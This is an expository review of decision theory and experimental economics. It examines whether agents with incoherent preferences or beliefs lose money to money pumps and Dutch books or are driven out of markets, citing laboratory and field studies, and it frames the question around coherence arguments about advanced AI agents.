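# Are incoherent choosers exploited or driven out in real markets? The evidence and what it implies for AI agents

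## What do incoherence, exploitation and being driven out mean?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, firm or machine) should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow. Decision theorists have proved that an incoherent agent, one whose preferences or beliefs clash in certain ways, will accept trades or bets that together leave it poorer whatever happens. Do such agents lose their money in real markets, and does competition then remove them? People who design AI agents (AI systems that act for a person or firm over several steps, for example by buying or negotiating) ask this because of an argument that Thornley (2023) sets out and disputes in *There are no coherence theorems*. The argument is that incoherent agents throw away value and sufficiently advanced agents will not, so advanced agents will be coherent. If the argument is sound, designers can predict that advanced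 systems will be coherent without knowing how anyone will build them. But if incoherent agents keep their money and survive in real markets, that prediction loses much of its support.

### Expected utility and its axioms

An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs conform to the axioms of expected utility theory. The expected utility of an act is an average of the values the agent puts on the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

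EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to record the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

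Few people could state such numbers for themselves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent behaves as if it had them and maximized their expected value if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

An agent satisfies *completeness* if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. An electrician who has never thought about becoming a singer or an astronaut may violate completeness. She prefers neither career, but she isn't indifferent between them either, because a $100 bonus for singing would not make her prefer it.

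*Transitivity* rules out preferences that go round in a circle. An agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, must like A at least as much as C. Gustafsson (2022) gives an everyday violation in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A coffee drinker has a sweet tooth but prefers less sugar when he can't taste the difference. He can't tell one lump from two, or two from three, so he prefers one to two and two to three. But he can tell one from three, so he prefers three to one.

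Under *independence*, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to one between B and C at the same odds, because C is the same either way. People break this axiom when they give extra weight to certainty. For example, an employee might choose a sure bonus of $2,400 over a scheme that pays $2,500 with a probability of 33%, $2,400 with 66% and nothing with 1%. The next year, there is a 66% chance that nobody gets a bonus, so the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and the employee chooses the chance of $2,500. Both choices look sensible, but no set of utilities is consistent with both. The first implies that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 × U($0), and the second implies the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses these figures to present the Allais paradox, which the economist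 Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s.

*Continuity* means, roughly, that however bad an outcome is, the agent would accept some gamble that includes it if its probability were small enough. Many people insist that they would never risk death for $10, but they would accept a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality demands all of this. Many hold that completeness is optional, and many people see nothing irrational in the Allais choices. "Incoherent" is therefore a technical term that does not imply an agent is foolish.

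Coherence covers beliefs as well as preferences. A coherent agent's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and it must give a certainty a probability of 1. If two events exclude each other, the probability it gives to one or the other happening must equal the sum of their separate probabilities.

### The money pump and the Dutch book

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any of them for the one it likes better. It starts with A. A dealer offers C, and the agent pays $1 for the swap. It pays another $1 to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. After three trades it has A again and is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump.

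Gustafsson shows how somebody might come to have preferences like these. A dean offers a job candidate a choice of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate would give up $500 of salary to move up one rank, but not $1,000 to move up two. He pays the dean $20 each time he swaps his contract for one he prefers, and after three swaps he is back to the contract he was first offered.

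An agent that foresees all three offers will not complete the cycle. It knows that if it accepted B it would then pay for A, ending with A and $3 less, so it prefers to stop at C. Gustafsson accepts this reply and rearranges the offers. The dealer first asks for $1, in return for which the agent keeps A and the dealing ends. If the agent refuses, the dealer offers B, and if it refuses again, C. The agent foresees that it would take C over A at the last step, and so would take B over C at the step before. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A to B even at a cost of $1. So it pays to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. The new arrangement works in theory, but it requires a dealer who controls the order of the offers and an agent who knows the full schedule in advance, and few real sellers and buyers meet those conditions.

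A round trip that costs money also doesn't prove that someone's preferences are circular. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveler who flies to Paris and comes home. She is back where she started and the airline has her fare, but she got the trip she paid for.

The counterpart for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It then considers $0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry. If it buys both for $1.20, exactly one will pay, so it loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If it assigned 0.4 to each instead, a bookmaker could buy both bets from it for $0.80 and collect $1.

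The argument goes back to Ramsey's *Truth and probability* (1931). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem that grew out of it, which is that if an agent's betting odds break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955: if the odds obey the rules, no such set exists, given some limits on the bets allowed. Neither theorem implies that anyone will lose money. Perhaps no bookmaker will notice the opportunity, and the agent can decline to bet. The agent may even be the side that gains. If it sold both rain bets at $0.60 each, it would make $0.20 whether or not it rained.

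The size of the flaw matters too, because perfect coherence is unattainable. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) point out in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that checking n beliefs against each other in pairs takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for a hundred beliefs. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a given amount of incoherence can cost a machine-learning model that revises its predictions as data come in. Such a model is incoherent if its current forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next batch of data. If D is the largest such gap over all events, and the model's liability is capped, the most that anyone can take from it for certain is D/(1+D) of its starting wealth. A model that puts the chance of rain at 0.6 today, and expects on average to put it at 0.5 after the next update,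 has a D of 0.1 and could lose up to about 9%. Even an opponent who places the best possible bets can therefore take only a small share for certain from a model with a small inconsistency.

### Four things that can happen to an incoherent agent

To say that incoherent agents "lose out" is to run together outcomes that call for different evidence.

Exploitation is a transfer from an agent to another party, such as the dealer or the bookmaker, that profits from the agent's mistake or inconsistency. Thornley likewise says that an agent picking an option worse by its own standards has hurt itself, but is exploited only if somebody else gains what it loses. The other party has to find the flaw and be able to trade on it.

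Waste doesn't require an exploiter. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro on someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and who will spend a lot of money on taxi rides. The drivers earn an ordinary fare and don't need to know anything about their passenger's preferences. If the passenger drives her own car instead, she still wastes fuel and time. The distinction matters in practice because exploiters have a reason to look for more victims and keep the ones they have, while nobody gains from prolonging pure waste.

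An agent can also lose its weight in the market. Economists say that a trader *vanishes* if its share of total consumption or wealth tends to zero over time, and *survives* otherwise. A trader can vanish without ever losing money. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth, and one grows richer by 5% a year and the other by 2%. After a century the slower one is about seven times as rich as at the start but owns only about 5% of their combined wealth. If the rates hold, it will vanish, though nobody has taken anything from it. Conversely, an agent can be exploited indefinitely without vanishing. A worker who pays avoidable bank fees out of every month's wages is a lifelong source of profit to the bank but stays in the market because the wages keep arriving. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes agents who choose badly, so that those who remain behave as if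 rational. Evidence that somebody lost money does not establish this, because that person may still be in the market.

The agent may instead learn, and refuse to go round the dealer's circle a second time. Arkes and colleagues ask whether incoherence is costly and, if it is, whether people fail to learn to avoid it. In market data, learning can look much like removal because both make incoherent choices rarer. But agents who learn are still in the market with most of their money, and they may be as incoherent as ever about other matters. Researchers have to follow individual agents over time to tell learning from removal.

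### Incoherence and error

Coherence is a relation among an agent's own attitudes, so a coherent agent can be badly wrong about the world. In an example from Arkes and colleagues, a person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and assigns a 1% probability that it does, has coherent beliefs. A similar conviction in Thabo Mbeki's South African government delayed antiretroviral treatment, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV *does* cause AIDS, but assigns a 1% probability that it does not, is nearly right, and a government with that belief would have bought the drugs. Yet this person is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, and a bookmaker could take 0.9 cents from them on each pair of one-dollar bets.

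Psychologists call agreement with the facts *correspondence*. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) recounts the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's argument that whether a study finds people competent will depend on whether it tests for coherence or correspondence. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) measured both in 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, by asking for probabilities related to prostate cancer screening. They checked the answers for consistency using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and for accuracy against the medical literature. Consistency and accuracy had a correlation of zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study shows that people can be consistent without being accurate, but it covered one small, unusual group and one subject, so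 it does not show how often this happens.

Reason and colleagues found something comparable in machine-learning models. They compared formulas for choosing which data to collect next that always agree if the model is coherent. With every approximate model they tried, the formulas picked different data on a substantial share of decisions, so incoherence affected which data were chosen. The harm from these disagreements depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

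Much of the evidence from real markets concerns error rather than incoherence. An investor who buys a share firmly believing it will double, and sees it halve, has lost money by being wrong but may still be coherent. We therefore need to check whether each study measures error or incoherence. Gustafsson requires that the exploiter in a money pump not rely on knowledge the agent lacks, because losing to a better-informed party need not be a sign of irrationality. We can use this condition as a test: the agent is incoherent if someone who knew only the agent's preferences and beliefs could be sure of a profit, and has made an error if the profit depends on knowing more about the world.

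Some behavior looks incoherent but is neither inconsistent nor mistaken. Arkes and colleagues use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but declines when there is only one. His preference between an apple and nothing seems to reverse, but he is following the same rule of good manners both times. Other behavior may reflect an error, an inconsistency, or both. A man who buys a year's gym membership in January and stops going in March may have overestimated his willpower, which is an error about himself, or he may have wanted different things in January and March, which is an inconsistency over time. The gym's attendance records would look the same in either case.

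## Have experimenters managed to run money pumps on people?

Experimenters have taken real money from people by leading them through a cycle of trades. The subjects soon stopped losing money this way, but it is less clear what they had learned. The experiments rely on an inconsistency called *preference reversal*, in which many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the large one.

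### Turning a preference reversal into a pump

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported the pattern in 1971. In an interview they transcribed, a college student had judged two bets played for points. The safer bet gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. The long shot gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. The bets are worth almost the same on average, 386 and 385 points. He chose the safer bet all three times he saw the pair, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

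Lichtenstein then talked him through a pump:

1. She sold him the long shot for 550 points, a price he had agreed it was worth.
2. She offered to swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred, and he accepted.
3. She bought the safer bet back for 401 points, one more than his own price for it.

He again had no bet, and he had lost 149 points. He laughed, asked how many times they were going to do this, and conceded that his answers were inconsistent. But he couldn't find a way to change them that he believed in. He said that cutting his price for the long shot to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational", and that he would still be happier playing the safer bet.

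His answers look circular because he prices the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400, yet chooses the safer bet. Either his preferences are intransitive or his ranking depends on whether he is asked to choose or to name a price. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) found that the second explanation accounts for most reversals. People overprice long shots, probably because the size of the prize weighs more heavily when they have to answer with a sum of money. To exploit this, a dealer has to ask for a price at one step and offer a swap at another. A dealer who only offers swaps will make nothing from someone whose prices are off but whose choices are transitive.

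### Gamblers and skeptical economists

Students may be careless with points. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where people played with their own money. A professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks, and 44 people, including seven casino dealers, completed 53 games. They played at 5 to 25 cents a chip, though they could have chosen chips worth up to $5. The largest win was $83.50 and the largest loss was $82.75.

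Players first chose between bets in pairs and later priced each bet, under a rule that rewarded honest pricing. The player named the lowest price at which he would sell the bet, and a spin of the roulette wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered; if not, he played it. Asking for more than the bet was worth to him could only make him miss an offer he preferred to the bet.

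When the bets were favorable, players chose the safer one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 10% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also used unfavorable bets, which players would pay to avoid. There the large figure was a possible loss, and players overpaid to escape it. This ruled out the explanation that players asked too much for long shots out of a habit of haggling or a wish to keep the exciting bets. The dealer never traded on any of these reversals, so the casino study shows only that people gambling with their own money made choices a money pump could exploit.

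In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit preference reversal as far as it applied to economics. According to *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), they paid one group a flat $7 and let another play for real, with prizes of up to $40 and bets worth between $1.35 and $3.86 on average. In the flat-fee group, 56% of choices of the safer bet were reversals, meaning that the person had put a higher price on the riskier bet. The figure was 70% in the group playing for real, and the surprised economists concluded that incentives made the effect stronger. Braga shows that this depends on the measure. People playing for money chose the safer bet less often, so reversals fell slightly as a share of all choices, from 29% to 26%. The effect survived on either measure. It also changed little when people were asked for the exact sum they considered as good as the bet, a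 wording meant to discourage haggling.

Some of these reversals may be slips. Suppose a share q of people truly prefer the safer bet, and that people pick the wrong bet with probability r when choosing and with probability s when pricing. The share who choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher is then

q(1 − r)s + (1 − q)r(1 − s)

The first term covers people who prefer the safer bet and misprice, and the second covers people who prefer the long shot and choose wrongly. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, found that no values of q, r and s fit the results when bets are purely hypothetical. When someone plays out the bets, even without paying the winners, the model is compatible with the data, and with real payments it generally fits as well as any model could. Yet payments hardly reduce reversals. In the earlier experiments they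 pooled, the rate was 41% without payments tied to the outcomes and 36% with them. *Preference Reversals*, a later replication by Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), found the usual pattern and attributed it to a mixture of noise and overpricing.

A trader can profit from a person's consistent bias, or from a random mistake if the trader can hold the person to it. Someone who accidentally priced a bet too high may well refuse to pay that price a minute later.

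### Carrying out the trades

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien held people to their answers in a 1985 experiment, which Braga recounts. Subjects saw six pairs of bets, chose one bet from each pair and priced every bet. They knew that the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers, but were not told about the pump. Afterwards, for every pair where a subject had chosen one bet but priced the other higher, the experimenter took the subject through the cycle of trades once. Someone who preferred the safer bet, but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, lost $2 of a $7 stake. The subjects then repeated all the tasks. A comparison group did the same tasks twice without the pump.

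| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Without the pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

A person loses the price gap on each trip round the cycle. Multiplying the gap by the number of reversals gives a rough loss of $8 a person in the first run, about the size of the stake, and just under $3 in the second. People lose far less when no one exploits their reversals. The economist Glenn Harrison calculated in 1994 that reversals in similar experiments cost people about 12 cents when a decision counted for real, though Braga argues that the true figure could be several times higher.

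Braga reads the table as showing that people become less inconsistent after being money-pumped. The effect on the number of reversals may be weaker than it looks, because the pumped group started with more of them and ended at almost the same level as the other group. The price gaps are stronger evidence, since they nearly halved in the pumped group and fell by less than a third in the other. People had at least changed their prices, but we can't tell from these averages whether they also changed their choices.

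Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) ran a simpler experiment that consisted only of the money pump. Their 83 subjects stated a preference and two "fair" prices for one pair of bets at a time, knowing that they would have to honor any trade their answers implied. If the answers conflicted, the subject made the full cycle of trades, lost the difference between the two prices, and answered again about the same pair until the answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third. Of the 40 people who had lost money to the pump before the third pair, one reversed on it, compared with six of the 43 who had not. Those 43 had been consistent until then, so the comparison probably understates how much the others had learned.

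So experimenters can run a money pump on people, but not for long. In these experiments, they also knew every subject's prices and preferences in advance, and no subject could back out. A swindler would usually lack these advantages.

### Consistency or wariness?

Chu and Chu's subjects never got to play the bets, so, as Braga points out, their opinions of the bets didn't matter. They could escape the pump just by putting the higher price on whichever bet they had said they preferred. A person could learn to do this without forming a more settled view of what any bet is worth.

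If that were all people learned, they should not change answers that nobody can exploit. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested this by applying market-like discipline in one setting and observing choices in another. Reversals declined in the second setting too, even though its choices were hypothetical and some of the lotteries offered experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering the prices they put on long shots, the change that Lichtenstein's student had resisted.

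*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) summarizes two results from a 2007 follow-up by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren. Explaining money pumps with made-up examples had the same effects as inflicting losses, which suggests that subjects understood the problem and weren't just reacting to having lost money. But after a real or imagined pump, people also tended to put lower values on improbable prizes offered alone, where there was no second bet to be inconsistent with. That looks more like a general suspicion of long shots than an attempt to be consistent.

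The two readings are compatible if people overpriced long shots to begin with, and there is good reason to think they did. In experiments by Tversky and colleagues, many people priced a long shot at one sum and then chose a smaller sum over it. Judged by their own choices, their prices were too high, so a lower price would be a correction. But suspicious people might lower their prices too far and start turning down long shots that are worth having. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare the new prices with choices between the same bets and sums of cash. On present evidence, people who are pumped learn something real about pricing gambles and apply it to other gambles. This gives no reason to expect that they would also stop making the Allais choices, which don't involve prices.

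### Markets without a pump

Few people meet a dealer like the one in Chu and Chu's experiment. Loomes and colleagues remark that transparent money pumps outside the laboratory are usually found only in confidence tricks, and that people probably protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep, than by having consistent preferences. Ordinary markets correct people's mistakes less directly. A bidder who overvalues an item may regret winning it, but one who overvalues it and still loses the auction pays nothing and gets no sign of the mistake.

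Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, nevertheless found that repeated auctions seemed to reduce the usual preference reversal. Groups of five people offered to sell the same bet five times in a row, and the lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price. Among those who chose the safer bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75% in the first auction to 28% in the fifth. But the opposite reversal rose from 8% to 33%, so errors remained common but became less one-sided. The sellers' bids also followed the previous price. Because this kind of auction sets the price near the bottom of the range of bids, people who copy it will lower their bids for long shots without learning anything about their own preferences.

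Loomes and colleagues removed this pull by letting the middle bid set the price. They had 175 students buy and sell two lotteries, an 81% chance of £4 and a 19% chance of £18, in auctions of six rounds each, and then choose between them. Six rounds of trading did almost nothing to make the students consistent. Selling prices contradicted the choices of 59 students in the first round and 61 in the sixth, although the usual direction of reversal became somewhat less dominant. Buying prices contradicted the choices of 49 students in the first round and 53 in the sixth.

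The economist Peter Bohm found market settings without the usual pattern. In one of his 1994 studies, none of 26 students bidding for two used cars clearly contradicted their stated preference. Braga doubts that choosing between a dull Volvo and a plush but unreliable Opel is much like choosing between a safer bet and a long shot. The students also had five days to make their answers consistent. Bohm's other study is harder to dismiss. Finance students bidding real money for delayed payments made few reversals, about equally in both directions. In hypothetical versions, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher value on the later one.

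There is better evidence that experience reduces the *endowment effect*, the tendency to demand more for giving something up than one would pay to get it. In a 2003 paper on a field experiment at a sports card market, the economist John List reported that the gap between the two prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. This comparison alone can't show that trading changed anyone, since people with a large gap may trade little and never become experienced. Laboratory auctions follow the same people over time, and in many of them the gap shrinks. Some of that shrinkage is again due to imitation. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler found that the gap for coffee mugs narrowed when the auction price came from one end of the bids and widened when it came from the other. But in the middle-price auctions of Loomes and colleagues, which avoid this problem, the gap in market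 prices was no longer distinguishable from zero by the sixth round. Individuals still asked for more than they would pay, though the difference was smaller than before.

This inconsistency is hard to exploit with a money pump. Someone who won't sell a mug for less than $7 or buy one for more than $3 can't be led to buy high and sell low, but he does miss trades that would have suited him. Experience doesn't remove every inconsistency, either. In 2002 List found that professional card dealers showed the "more is less" effect, in which people value a set of goods less after someone adds to it.

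## Do inconsistent choosers end up poorer?

The most direct study found that Dutch people who chose more consistently in an experiment also had more household wealth, but it could not show that inconsistency had made the less consistent people poorer. To study the question outside a money-pump experiment, researchers first need a way to detect inconsistency in what people buy.

### How purchases reveal inconsistency

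Suppose a shopper buys only bread and soup. In the first week, bread costs $2 a loaf and soup $1 a can, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 cans for $10. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 cans, again for $10. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $8 and kept $2. If she always prefers more to less, no stable ranking of baskets fits both choices.

Economists say that a person reveals a preference for basket A over basket B by buying A when B costs no more. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of such preferences leads from A to B, the person never buys B when A is strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if purchases satisfy GARP, they maximize some utility function.

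GARP is weaker than full coherence because it requires a complete and transitive ranking but not independence. Someone with a stable ranking that leads to the Allais choices can therefore pass. The test can also miss inconsistency. If the shopper's budget doubles while prices barely change, she can afford everything she could before and more, so her two purchases won't contradict each other however she spends the money.

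### What a dealer could take

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed a measure of how serious a violation is in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They imagine a dealer who can buy each basket at the prices of the week when it was cheaper, and sell it to the shopper at the prices she actually paid. He buys the bread basket for $8 and sells it for $10, then does the same with the soup basket. The money pump index is his profit as a share of her spending. If she buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, it is

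MPI = [p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′)

For this shopper it is (2 + 2)/20, or 20%. In a longer cycle, the dealer adds up the gaps at every step.

The index measures what someone could have extracted from her, but nobody did. Echenique and colleagues call the dealer "a fictional character", and he is unlikely to exist in practice. He would have to know in advance what she was going to buy. He could store a soup basket from the first week to the second, but he couldn't sell her bread in the first week at a price the shop only offered in the second. Even if he managed both trades, she would pay him the same $20 she paid the shop. The $4 is closer to waste than to exploitation, since she could have had the same two baskets for $16 by buying each in the other week.

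A profit for the dealer doesn't prove that the shopper is inconsistent, either. Suppose she has only $7 in the second week and buys 1 loaf and 3 cans. She satisfies GARP because she could no longer afford the $8 bread basket. The dealer would still make $4 by buying the two baskets for $8 and $5 and selling them for $10 and $7. The index avoids this problem by counting only purchases that break GARP. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of money pump, which correspond to two definitions of utility maximization.

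### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the supermarket purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern US city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases, nearly all of them food, into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 (80%) broke GARP at least once. But the typical violator did so in only two of the 325 possible pairs of periods, and the index averaged about 6%. The average household spent $213 a month on food, so 6% is about $12.80 for each month in a violating pair. A dealer who ran the pump once on each of the two pairs would have made roughly $50 over two years, or about 1% of what the household spent on food.

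Some of these violations may not be real. The records gave shelf prices, but shoppers with coupons paid less. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors as large as the coupon discounts, they found no violation too large to have come from a consistent shopper. Their test is biased towards that result, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could reject consistency for only about 5% of violations. They also tested whether changes in taste could explain the violations. If people like ice cream more in summer, for example, violations should be larger between summer and winter than between winter and spring, but they were not.

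The number of violations is a poor measure of how carefully people shop. In simulations where households divided their spending among the products at random, only three or four of the 494 broke GARP, which made random shoppers look far more consistent than real ones.

The index is also difficult to calculate, because 26 periods can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. Echenique and colleagues stopped at cycles of four periods. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed in a comment on the paper that finding the average or median index over all cycles is too hard to be practical for large sets of supermarket data. Stopping at four periods probably has little effect on the count of violators in this sample, since checking cycles of three and four periods as well as pairs added only one household.

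The index was higher in households with lower incomes. That could mean inconsistency keeps people poor, but these households may have used more coupons, which would make their recorded prices less accurate. The data don't measure wealth.

### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured both in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. They gave 25 problems each to 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each problem, the subject divided a budget between two accounts whose points had different prices. The computer then picked one problem and paid out one of its two accounts, each with a 50% chance, at €0.25 a point. Prices varied randomly between problems, which gave inconsistent people many opportunities to break GARP.

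Each subject's score was the largest fraction to which their budgets could be cut to remove all violations. The bread-and-soup shopper would score 0.8, because the basket she turned down always cost 80% of what she spent. The Dutch average was 0.881, a budget cut of about 12%. The American households needed a cut of only 2% to 3% on the same measure, but their shopping gave them far fewer chances to contradict themselves.

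Choi and colleagues then compared each household's wealth, excluding pensions, with the score of the person who managed its finances. In their main sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation, age, sex and family. Other versions of the analysis gave 15% to 19%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about 3% to 33%. The main analysis left out households with negative wealth because it used the logarithm of wealth, which is undefined for negative numbers. When they analyzed wealth in euros to include these households, the link remained but was statistically weaker.

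The estimate barely changed when Choi and colleagues accounted for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan, which might otherwise explain why consistent people were wealthier. Home ownership may be one route from better decisions to wealth. People who scored one standard deviation higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to own their home, and Dutch tax law strongly favors owners with a mortgage.

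The choices in the experiment can't have caused the gap in wealth, since nobody could win more than €25. Choi and colleagues see the score as a sign of a general ability to make decisions, including decisions about money. Some of this ability may be ordinary intelligence. Part of the panel had taken a three-question test designed to tempt people into hasty wrong answers, and each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth. Controlling for the test results somewhat reduced the estimated link between consistency and wealth. A longer test taken by everyone might have reduced it further. Wealth could also affect consistency, for example if richer people get more practice with financial choices. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people over time, or train a random group to choose consistently and see whether they became richer.

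If better decision-makers do grow richer, it may be because they avoid errors rather than inconsistencies. Someone who always put everything into the same account would get a perfect score for consistency, even though this often means buying the more expensive points for the same chance of being paid. Almost exactly this pattern appeared in 29 subjects. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score that also penalized anyone who bought fewer of the cheaper points, which is a mistake whatever the person's attitude to risk. The stricter score did not help to predict wealth once they had included the plain one. This is some evidence that consistency itself matters, but they suspect the stricter score is just a noisier measure of the same ability.

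It is also unclear how general that ability is. Another team had used a different experiment on the same panel to estimate how often each person chose at random. Among the 624 people who took part in both experiments, this measure correlated only 0.18 with the consistency score. Yet a better score on each measure was associated with greater wealth when the analysis included both. If both reflect an ability to decide well, they seem to measure different parts of it.

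### Inconsistent subjects who earned more

*Inconsistency Pays?* (Berg, Eckel and Johnson, 2010) reported the opposite relationship in an experiment with 881 Canadians. They made 40 choices between $65 at one date and a larger sum later, and 32 choices involving risk. The study classed people as time-inconsistent if the reward they required for waiting a month or a year changed when the wait began at a different date. By this standard 758 were inconsistent, and on average they had higher expected earnings from the 72 choices than the consistent subjects. The difference persisted after adjustments for risk-taking, household income and other characteristics.

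Much of the explanation is that many consistent people consistently refused to wait for more money. Among those who gave the same answers about a one-month wait whether it began today or in a year, the most common answer was never to wait, even for $75.83 instead of $65, a return of 200% a year. Never waiting earns the least possible from these choices and always waiting earns the most, though both are perfectly consistent. Many inconsistent subjects earned more than those who never waited because they waited some of the time. This doesn't directly explain why inconsistent subjects also earned more from the risky choices.

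Earnings may be the wrong measure. A person who prefers $65 today to $75.83 next month is no worse off by his own standards for taking the $65. It is also not always inconsistent to want a larger reward for waiting through one month than through another. Someone with rent due this week has good reason to be impatient now and patient about next year.

The 553 subjects whom Berg, Eckel and Johnson classed as violating expected utility theory also earned more, but many of them may not have violated it. The researchers counted 422 of them as violators because they chose a certain $60 over one of two gambles but not over the other. The first gamble offered an even chance of $120 or nothing, and the second an even chance of $80 or $40. Suppose that $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 have utilities of 0, 45, 60, 80 and 100. The first gamble is then worth 50 and the second 62.5, so a coherent agent would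 refuse the first and accept the second. Other utilities fit the reverse pattern. The group's higher earnings are therefore weak evidence that incoherence pays.

### A search for evidence of harm

Arkes and colleagues knew of no other study that had tested whether incoherence can be profitable. They found almost as little evidence that it leaves people worse off. In 107 articles on money pumps or Dutch books and transitivity, they found no case of anyone being continually exploited through circular choices among three or more options. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four measured a cost, all in laboratory money pumps. They also checked 200 publications on another inconsistency, in which adding an option changes someone's choice between the existing ones, and none showed that it made anyone worse off. Finally, they asked a mailing list of about 1,000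 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents suggested ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look, and it used hypothetical bets.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for harm does not show that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or looked for it, found none and not published the result. Another possibility is that people often don't act on their incoherent beliefs. In the survey of economists about prostate cancer screening, Berg and colleagues found that men's beliefs about the test did not explain whether they had taken it, so an inconsistency in those beliefs could hardly have done them much harm.

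Philosophers such as Julia Staffel have extended Dutch book arguments to show that agents with limited abilities still have reason to be approximately coherent. This is a reply to the review's point that perfect coherence is unattainable, but it too concerns possible rather than actual losses to a bookmaker.

A more practical objection is that the review's search was too narrow. Its search terms included "money pump" and "preference reversal" but not "revealed preference", and it does not discuss the Dutch study, which is the strongest evidence that inconsistent people are poorer. But that study would only partly answer the review, because it found a correlation and did not identify any loss caused by inconsistency.

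## Does competition drive out firms that do not maximize profit?

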